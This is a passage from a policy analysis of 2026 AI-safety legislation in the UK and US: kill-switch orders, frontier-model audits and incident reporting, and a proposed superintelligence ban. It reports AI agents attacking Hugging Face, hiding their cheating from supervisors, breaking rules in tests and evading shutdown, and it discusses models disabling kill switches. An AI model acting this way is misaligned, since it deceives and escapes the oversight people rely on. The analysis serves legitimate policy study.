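Baroness Kidron also proposed "red lines" for AI products. No one could offer a product in the UK until its developer had shown the AI Security Institute that it could not evade human oversight or copy itself dangerously. That would amount to a licence, and few developers could prove that a model is incapable of something. Lord Tarassenko proposed giving the institute statutory powers, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights preferred a separate law, and in September 2026 it called for a wide-ranging AI bill.

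On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing more of them, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it more alarmingly, as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The two descriptions are compatible, because officials investigating an incident at OpenAI would have to question a foreign company, but neither mentions a power to shut a model down.

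| | H.R. 9917 | NC12 in the Commons | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State, if regulations grant the power | The same |
| What must have happened | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | A network compromise linked to an available AI system, with a catastrophic risk | The same, but any AI system operating from a data centre counts |
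| Who must act | The company that offers the model | Data centres | Data centres and AI providers |
| Required drills | None | Regular exercises | Regular exercises |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | An offence, with no penalty stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Report to the legislature | No deadline | Seven days | Seven days |

### How much disruption is acceptable

A shutdown would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the emergency. A data centre may serve hospitals, banks and shops as well as an AI company, and a popular model may be part of thousands of other products. Both proposals allow narrower orders. The British minister could order a data centre to stop one AI system and keep the rest running, and the American Secretary could order a company to slow a model down.

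How sure a minister should be before shutting down a model depends on the costs of the shutdown and of the attack it might prevent. According to government figures in ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, a cyber attack that cut off electricity in London and the south-east could cost up to £442 billion over five years. Suppose that switching off a widely used model for a week would cost £5 billion. At the £442 billion figure, the shutdown would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than 5 ÷ 442, or about 1.1 percentage points.

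So a minister could be right to act on weak evidence. But one who always did so would order about 88 shutdowns for each attack prevented, and the public would not tolerate many. A gentler measure that cost £500 million would need to lower the chance of an attack by only about 0.11 percentage points to be justified. This is a good reason to make the graduated steps in H.R. 9917 compulsory, so that officials facing an uncertain threat have an option between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

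Supporters of the American bill also argue that control makes AI more useful. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust companies that can stop their AI agents. If he is right, most companies will build good shutdown switches for commercial reasons, and the law will cost them little. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. The poll is stronger evidence that voters want to require a switch than that they want to let the government use it.

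### Who might misuse the power

An official who can switch off a company's main product can use that power to pressure the company for unrelated reasons. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary, whom the president appoints, decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, whereas the British amendment requires reasonable grounds. The idea of a model concealing an "intention" is also vague enough for an administration to use against a company it dislikes.

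Lieu replies that the government already has such a power and uses it badly. His office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use export law against Anthropic in June, under rules that allow very little court review. H.R. 9917 would at least provide a list of incidents, a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and a right to go to court. This is a strong argument for a dedicated law, but the bill would not stop a president from using export law again. Its sponsors could add a clause to prevent that.

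Some people in Britain worry more about the United States cutting off their technology than about their own government doing so. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the American decision to withdraw Fable 5 from foreigners as a reason not to depend on foreign suppliers. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a shutdown power was a necessary safeguard but "only solves half the problem". In his view, reliance on foreign technology firms already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost sells a British alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, but the concern is common. In a survey by Proton, which also competes with large American technology companies, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services.

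An order under H.R. 9917 could cut off British hospitals and other users from an American model, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to consult or warn another government. A British power to shut systems down could not restore that access. Only backup systems or suppliers in other countries would help.

### Whether a switch would work

Semafor questions kill switches because a clever model may know about the switch and disable it. This is a serious problem if the switch is a program on the same computers as the model, but much less serious if people can cut the power or the network connection from outside, because that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. NC12's focus on data centres and regular exercises is more promising here than a general duty to keep a technical capability.

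Speed is harder to deal with. OpenAI's agents had finished their attack a week before the company identified them, so no order could have stopped it. Even if officials noticed an emergency at once, the American Secretary would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other departments while the agents kept working. The companies' own monitoring would usually have to stop an attack like July's. A government order is more useful when a company disagrees that there is an emergency, or when the danger lasts for days.

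Attackers could also target the switch. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled much of their public transport. A secure channel through which a minister can turn off data centres would interest the same kind of attacker. Engineers can reduce that risk, for example by having data centre staff confirm each order by telephone before acting on it, though this would delay the shutdown by a few minutes.

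## The FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports and the place of state law

A shutdown order depends on officials learning in time that something has gone wrong inside an AI company. On 23 July 2026, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a bill that would give officials more information about such problems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Larger developers would also have to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. The bill would bar states from imposing similar duties. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte has not agreed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on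 the bill since 23 July, when it was referred to two House committees.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have frozen for three years state laws on how companies build AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. IAPP saw this as a large expansion of the audits in the Illinois bill. The freeze and the audits would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

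On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the freeze (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Lieu and the other chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

The sponsors then narrowed the restriction on states to three subjects related to catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. But the July bill dropped the expiry date, so its limits on states would be permanent. It also left out the draft's $300 million for the government's testing centre, CAISI, and its protections for whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical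 Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the removal of the whistleblower protections. Employees are often the first to know when a company ignores its own safety plan, so an audit law that doesn't protect them gives up a readily available source of evidence.

### Who is covered

The bill sorts developers into three groups. The money tests count a company and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months.

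| Group | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and report risks from internal use every three months |
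| Very large frontier developer | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Also keep a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The spending test covers companies that have lighter duties under the state laws. A start-up that had spent $2 billion in three years and earned $100 million would count as large under this bill, but not under California's SB 53, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in a single year. A laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would still have only the basic duties.

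A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models, whereas the European Commission can designate smaller models itself.

The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. In California, New York and Illinois, a company mostly decides how demanding its framework is, so a federal minimum could be an improvement. The size of the improvement would depend on the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. An administration that disliked AI regulation could set a minimum that every company already meets.

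### Two kinds of audit

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The sponsors took most of this from Illinois, including the bans on financial ties and on fees that depend on the result.

The largest companies would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those plans were adequate. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary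 of Commerce within 72 hours.

In a document on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". However, verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. To counter this, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to record problems in writing. The bill also gives them immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may attract more verifiers but removes another reason to be careful.

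The bill sets no penalty for a company that rejects recommended fixes. The company would have to respond to the recommendations in writing, and the Under Secretary could write rules on when companies must act on them, but the bill itself doesn't require corrective action.

Under the Act's standard, risk mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $60 billion of benefits a year, and the worst accident it might cause would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, a 5% yearly chance of that accident would be acceptable, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. Few people would call a company in that position well controlled. The standard also allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous, and verifiers would have to estimate the probability of an event that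 has never happened.

### What an audit can show about control

Auditors can check some parts of a company's control over its models with confidence. They can find out who has access to a model's weights, whether its logs are complete, and whether staff can shut it down within the time the company claims. They can also test the company's monitoring software by staging escape attempts. If the software catches all of 60 staged attempts, it probably misses fewer than 5% of attempts of that kind. The test doesn't cover methods the auditor hadn't thought of, which a more capable model might try.

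It's much harder to show that a model has no tendency to escape, and outside evaluations in 2026 give some idea of the limits of testing. Testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release, but the government later restricted the model over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. The testing supported the claim that broad jailbreaks were hard to find, but could not show that there were none of any kind.

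The UK's AI Security Institute discovered its agents' unsanctioned actions in July only because it ran the models. An auditor who read a company's framework would not have learned about them. But the institute may not have noticed the actions for days, so even expert evaluators can lose track of what they are testing. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face suggests that outsiders with good records can explain a failure of control after it happens, but it is weaker evidence that they could have predicted it.

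These cases suggest that verifiers should spend more time testing systems than reviewing policies. The bill would allow this by requiring companies to give verifiers access to systems, staff and unredacted records. It lets each verifier choose its own methods, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary, because there is no agreed standard.

The sponsors seem to expect a shortage of verifiers too. The largest companies would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation with the capacity to do the work, so the duty would never begin if none qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they were. Independent verifiers may be hard to find because many people with relevant experience have worked for the developers.

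### Incident reports and penalties

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe that one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Critical safety incidents are unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

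This is close to SB 53, except that California counts stolen weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt. The federal bill would count them anyway, and only its rule on deception exempts tests designed to produce the behaviour. OpenAI would therefore have found it hard to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. The deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after tracing it to its own agents, but the duty would also apply to a company that preferred to keep quiet. Members of the public could also submit reports, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the government before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

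The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a cautious company might report every time a chatbot disobeys an instruction, while another might report only an agent that nobody could stop. A definition with a few examples would help, and the sponsors could adapt the one in the kill-switch bill.

Fines for breaking the reporting and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, ten times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The US Attorney General would enforce the rules, and any state attorney general who opted in to receive the reports could also enforce them. Trahan's office says this would ensure that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

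### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This power would cover training and internal use as well as released products, so the Secretary could restrict an unreleased model during a test. H.R. 9917 might not cover such a model. The Secretary's power would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face unless officials expected much greater harm to follow.

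A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. The company could get a hearing within 30 days of asking, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, bring up to ten years in prison.

These time limits are better than the open-ended orders in H.R. 9917, but the courts would have a smaller role at the start. Except for constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final. A company could lose a model for 45 days because of a mistaken preliminary judgement, more than twice as long as the 18 days that the export controls restricted Anthropic's models.

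The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The provision seems aimed at cases like the export order. An administration could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals, and argue that the limit didn't apply.

### Trahan's November outline

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a revised outline of the bill. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, it made three main changes. Federal law would displace only less strict state laws, and companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident. Companies would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with few people involved, and let auditors check it.

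Recursive self-improvement matters for human control because people exercise much of that control while building a model. Researchers choose the training data, notice odd results and decide whether to continue. If AI systems take over this work, fewer people will understand why the next model behaves as it does. Each model would also help to build and test its successor, so a model with an unintended goal could pass it on, accidentally or deliberately.

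Speed is also a problem. If AI systems that do research enabled a company to produce a new model every six weeks, a verifier reporting every six months would be looking back over about four generations, and the latest might already be building the next. The safeguards in most current proposals apply to one model at a time and depend on people having time to act on the results.

The July bill addresses this only indirectly, through the quarterly reports on risks from internal use. A more useful disclosure might include how much of a company's training code no person had reviewed, how much computing power AI systems could use for their own experiments, and which decisions still needed human approval. Auditors could check these against the company's records, so they would be easier to verify than a claim that a model is safe. A company would object that such figures reveal how fast its research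 is going, so the details would probably have to be confidential.

Trahan had not released bill text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. In a July statement (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte), he stressed that regulation should keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". His office promoted the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but the outline drops much of that aim.

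### One national rule or fifty

Pre-emption means federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Under the July bill, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, apply general laws such as those against fraud, and set rules for their own agencies.

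The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. A favourable analysis from the think tank FAI reads it as covering only new state laws, which would leave the three existing ones in force. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The summary is probably the better guide to what the sponsors wanted, though a court would start with the text.

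If the summary is right, the bill would leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. If it became law on 1 July 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce SB 53's duties to report incidents and publish frameworks. The Commerce Department would have until 28 December 2027 to set up its own system for incident reports, and companies would have until July 2028 to publish their federal frameworks. The largest companies might not need a verifier until the end of 2028, even if the department met every deadline. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Adding a single sentence to the bill could do this, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

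Supporters of a single federal rule say that companies can't follow fifty different state rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-empting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

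The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. Only three states have comprehensive frontier laws, and they are nearly identical. The companies they regulate most heavily can afford lawyers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, worries about costs to smaller businesses, but few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations. Still, the three laws already have different reporting deadlines, and other states may pass laws that differ more.

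Opponents reply that states act when Congress doesn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". He accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objects to the June draft's three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill's restriction is narrower but has no end date.

A federal minimum, often called a floor, would settle part of this dispute by giving every state basic protection and letting states add more. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. Lieu would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a maximum, according to Broadband Breakfast.

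Industry would get less from a federal minimum, because companies could still face fifty sets of extra rules. Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only from companies with over $500 million in revenue. That law would be stricter than the federal bill for companies above the threshold and weaker for those below it. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, the state's deadline could stand for large companies while the federal rule covered everyone else, but if they compared whole laws, the result would be hard to predict. Trahan's eventual text should specify which method applies.

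### The administration and the laboratories

The Trump administration wants a single, light national rule and has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

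Neil Chilson defends that request in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026). He says it would let states keep their general laws, decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. He mainly worries that states will hold developers responsible for harm that other people cause with the developers' models. That is a reasonable concern about some AI laws, but SB 53 and its successors mostly regulate what developers themselves do.

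Butler argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal one, but federal pressure can still lead states to drop bills or weaken laws. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

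The leading laboratories have been more willing to accept audits than this fight might suggest. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic joined the lobbying against the Illinois audit law. The companies that signed the White House Accord have already promised to use outside auditors, and the bill's emergency orders would provide part of the statutory process that Anthropic requested in June. None of this commits any of them to supporting a federal minimum that lets states demand more.

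### Rival plans for the next Congress

Lieu is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" that would also set a federal minimum. It could compete with Trahan's bill, or the two could merge, since both seem to treat state law the same way. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have released an outline of another AI bill. Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The caucus plans to help write and advance AI bills, but it cannot send one to the House floor.

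Obernolte and Lieu have worked together before, and two of their bills could fill the gap on whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025. The American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals, has been in committee since April 2026. Neither committee has yet debated and amended its bill. Incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI, which could take some of this work from them.

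House Democrats will have the votes to pass a bill without Obernolte, but it would need some Republican votes in the Senate. Trahan's changes might lose her that support, and Trump could veto a bill that left the states free to go further.

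## The bill to ban superintelligence

Most of the proposals in Congress would let companies keep building more capable AI under closer supervision. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had made rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system.

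Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill was only announced on 3 September, which some reports, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, give as the date of introduction. The press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as "forthcoming".

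### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between 3 and 23 September. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered models already on sale, which match people at many tasks. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". S. 2938, like the earlier summary, counts systems that only match people as superintelligence, but it doesn't ban them.

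A system also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". The earlier summary said "overthrowing or undermining", which a prosecutor could have stretched to cover a chatbot good at propaganda. Either test is enough by itself, so a specialised system that could design a pandemic virus might legally be superintelligence even if it could do nothing else. The second test covers misuse as well as loss of control, since it doesn't depend on who directs the system. Casar said he feared superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

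### Proving it before anyone has built it

To apply the first test to a finished system, a regulator would need a list of domains and a human standard for each. The way the list divides domains could decide the result. If the regulator listed 20 domains and a model beat people in 11, including three branches of programming, the model would count as superintelligent because it won in most of them. If the regulator had listed programming as a single domain, the model would have won in 9 of 18, exactly half, and would not count.

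The sponsors' release doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. If the standard were an average adult, some current models may already meet it. If it were the best person alive, a system could become very dangerous before the ban applied. An experienced professional seems the most workable standard, though the department would still have to decide how to compare AI systems with professionals in fields such as diplomacy, where performance isn't scored.

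Before a system exists, a regulator can only forecast what it will be able to do. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are worse at forecasting when it will acquire a particular skill. The department could reduce the uncertainty by requiring tests during training. For a run of 10^27 operations, testing at 10^25 and again each time the total doubled would mean about seven tests before training ended. The developer would stop if a test showed that the model was close to the limit. The tests wouldn't catch abilities that the finished model gained later, when someone gave it better tools.

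The second test is harder because testers can't stage the overthrow of a government in a laboratory. They would have to divide the task into skills, such as breaking into computers, raising money, persuading people and avoiding shutdown, and measure each one separately. They would then have to judge whether a system with all of these skills could also disempower humanity, and competent testers could easily disagree. The number of copies matters too. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, and testing one agent would have revealed little about what the group could do.

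The sponsors partly avoid these problems by also restricting systems that show early signs of superintelligence. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the signs include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. Stan (2026) adds in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

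Testers can look for these signs in existing models, so this part of the bill could affect companies soonest. HK01 reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding a system that shows them. Read strictly, that could outlaw some models now in use, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all broken into other organisations' computers during tests that went wrong. But the sponsors' release gives the department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model once it had removed them. The company would have to show that the model had lost those capabilities and had not just learned to hide them.

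### What the pause would reach

The compute threshold for the pause is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the US state laws. It is about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above that level by the middle of 2025, and there are more now. The pause would therefore apply to many fairly ordinary models as well as the few most capable ones.

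The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, and that companies could not deploy unreleased ones. The effects would differ according to a model's stage:

| Model | Probable effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| Above the threshold and already in public use | Customers could keep using it, but the developer could not retrain or change it. |
| Above the threshold, with published weights | People could keep running their copies, but could not fine-tune them. |
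| Finished but unreleased | The developer could not deploy it. |
| Still in training | Training would have to stop. |
| Below the threshold | Work could continue, unless the model showed signs of superintelligence. |

The freeze on existing models could make some of them less safe. Developers often retrain a model after someone finds a way around its safeguards, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. They could not do this during the pause. They might be able to add a filter outside the model, but a strict official could call that a modification of the system. An exemption for safety repairs would help, but someone would have to check that companies didn't describe every improvement as a repair. The new department couldn't check this before it opened, but the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, CAISI, perhaps could.

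The rule on fine-tuning would affect people who have never trained a large model. A law firm that adapted Meta's Llama 3.1-405B to its own contracts would break the law, even though the extra computation would be tiny. It could use a smaller model instead.

The scope of the pause also depends on whether "deploy" includes using a model inside the company that made it. If it doesn't, a developer could use a finished but unreleased model for its own research throughout the pause. That could be dangerous, since the July attack began in a company's internal test.

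The pause would have no fixed end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. That would depend mostly on Congress, which would have to fund the department, and the president, who would appoint the Secretary. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while President Trump would have an incentive to fill them quickly and issue lenient rules. The Secretary would adjust the threshold every year, so a later administration could also change how many models the law covered.

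### Approval after the pause

Stan reports that any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department once the pause ended. Each model would also need approval before release. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable.

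The department could block a model's release, a power missing from S. 2938, and could shut models down, a power similar to the one in the kill-switch bill. Trump's June order on frontier models ruled out this kind of compulsory licensing. The department would set the standard for approval by rule, with advice from a board of AI experts, so the bill's effect after the pause would depend heavily on who ran the department. But companies would know whom to ask and could argue their case before a release, whereas Anthropic had no chance to argue its case before the export order.

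### Who could go to prison

Company decision-makers, and individuals who don't belong to a company, could face the heaviest penalties, fines and up to 20 years in prison, if they recklessly broke certain provisions of the law. Other employees could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years, according to HK01. In their release, the sponsors say the penalties also cover attempts to get around the ban or the pause, and they compare the prison term to the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

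In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Suppose a company's engineers estimate that a planned training run will take 0.9 × 10^25 operations, but it ends up taking 1.05 × 10^25. An executive who relied on a careful estimate would probably not be reckless, but one who had read a warning that the total could reach 1.2 × 10^25 and told the engineers to continue might be.

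Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which according to MeriTalk is a court case that forces a company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. California's SB 53, by comparison, has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Boards would take the threat of dissolution seriously, but officials might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models hospitals and banks rely on. A large fine for lesser violations would give officials a penalty they were more likely to use.

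### The case for a ban

The central argument for a ban is that people could not correct a mistake. A system more capable than its makers might resist being changed or switched off. Nobody knows how to prove in advance that it won't, and if it did resist, people might not get a second attempt. In an interview published in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control".

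This year's escapes support the first step of that argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors and admitted to one another that they were breaking their instructions. These incidents show that current models can knowingly break rules, but not that developers will never learn to prevent it, so they are better evidence for a pause than for a permanent ban.

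AP reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette, which carries a 17% risk of death with one bullet in six chambers. These are personal judgements that nobody can check, and Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes much milder than extinction. But the argument for a ban doesn't depend on odds that high. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. A critic can reply that this reasoning would justify banning almost anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so supporters still need some evidence that the probability isn't negligible.

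Employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that risk. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. They know the technology well, but people who sign a statement in favour of a ban are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

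Sanders's office also points out that the large developers have said they would halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely. Even a company that means this has a reason to keep going, because it would fall behind its rivals if it stopped alone. So every developer could want a pause without any of them starting one. A law that stopped them all at once would remove that problem among American companies.

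### Foreign developers

The bill wouldn't solve the problem of competition from abroad. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, dismissed a moratorium on AI as "idiocy" because it "simply means China's going to move quicker". Many in Washington share his view, including some Democrats.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. In an interview reproduced in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares this to Cold War agreements. That precedent is somewhat encouraging, because rivals who distrusted each other did sign and keep arms treaties. But inspectors could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers. The provision also binds only the US government.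 American companies would have to stop immediately, while talks with China could take years.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the builder of a superintelligence could control it. The sponsors assume it couldn't, in which case building one first would be no advantage, and an American ban would protect Americans from at least one source of danger. Warner seems to assume it could, in which case a country that held back alone might be at the mercy of one that hadn't. A ban that took full effect only when other leading countries adopted one would partly address both concerns, though it would offer no protection in the meantime.

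### Vague words and long sentences

US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A ban on AI that exceeds people in "most domains" could be challenged on that ground, especially since it carries 20 years in prison. The sponsors can reply that the recklessness requirement protects anyone who makes an honest mistake, and that the department's rules could settle the details. The rules would only help with conduct after they were published. Until then, prosecutors could enforce the pause much more easily than the ban, because anyone can calculate whether a planned run will exceed 10^25 operations. Congress could also limit the prison terms to violations of specific, measurable rules.

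### What people would give up

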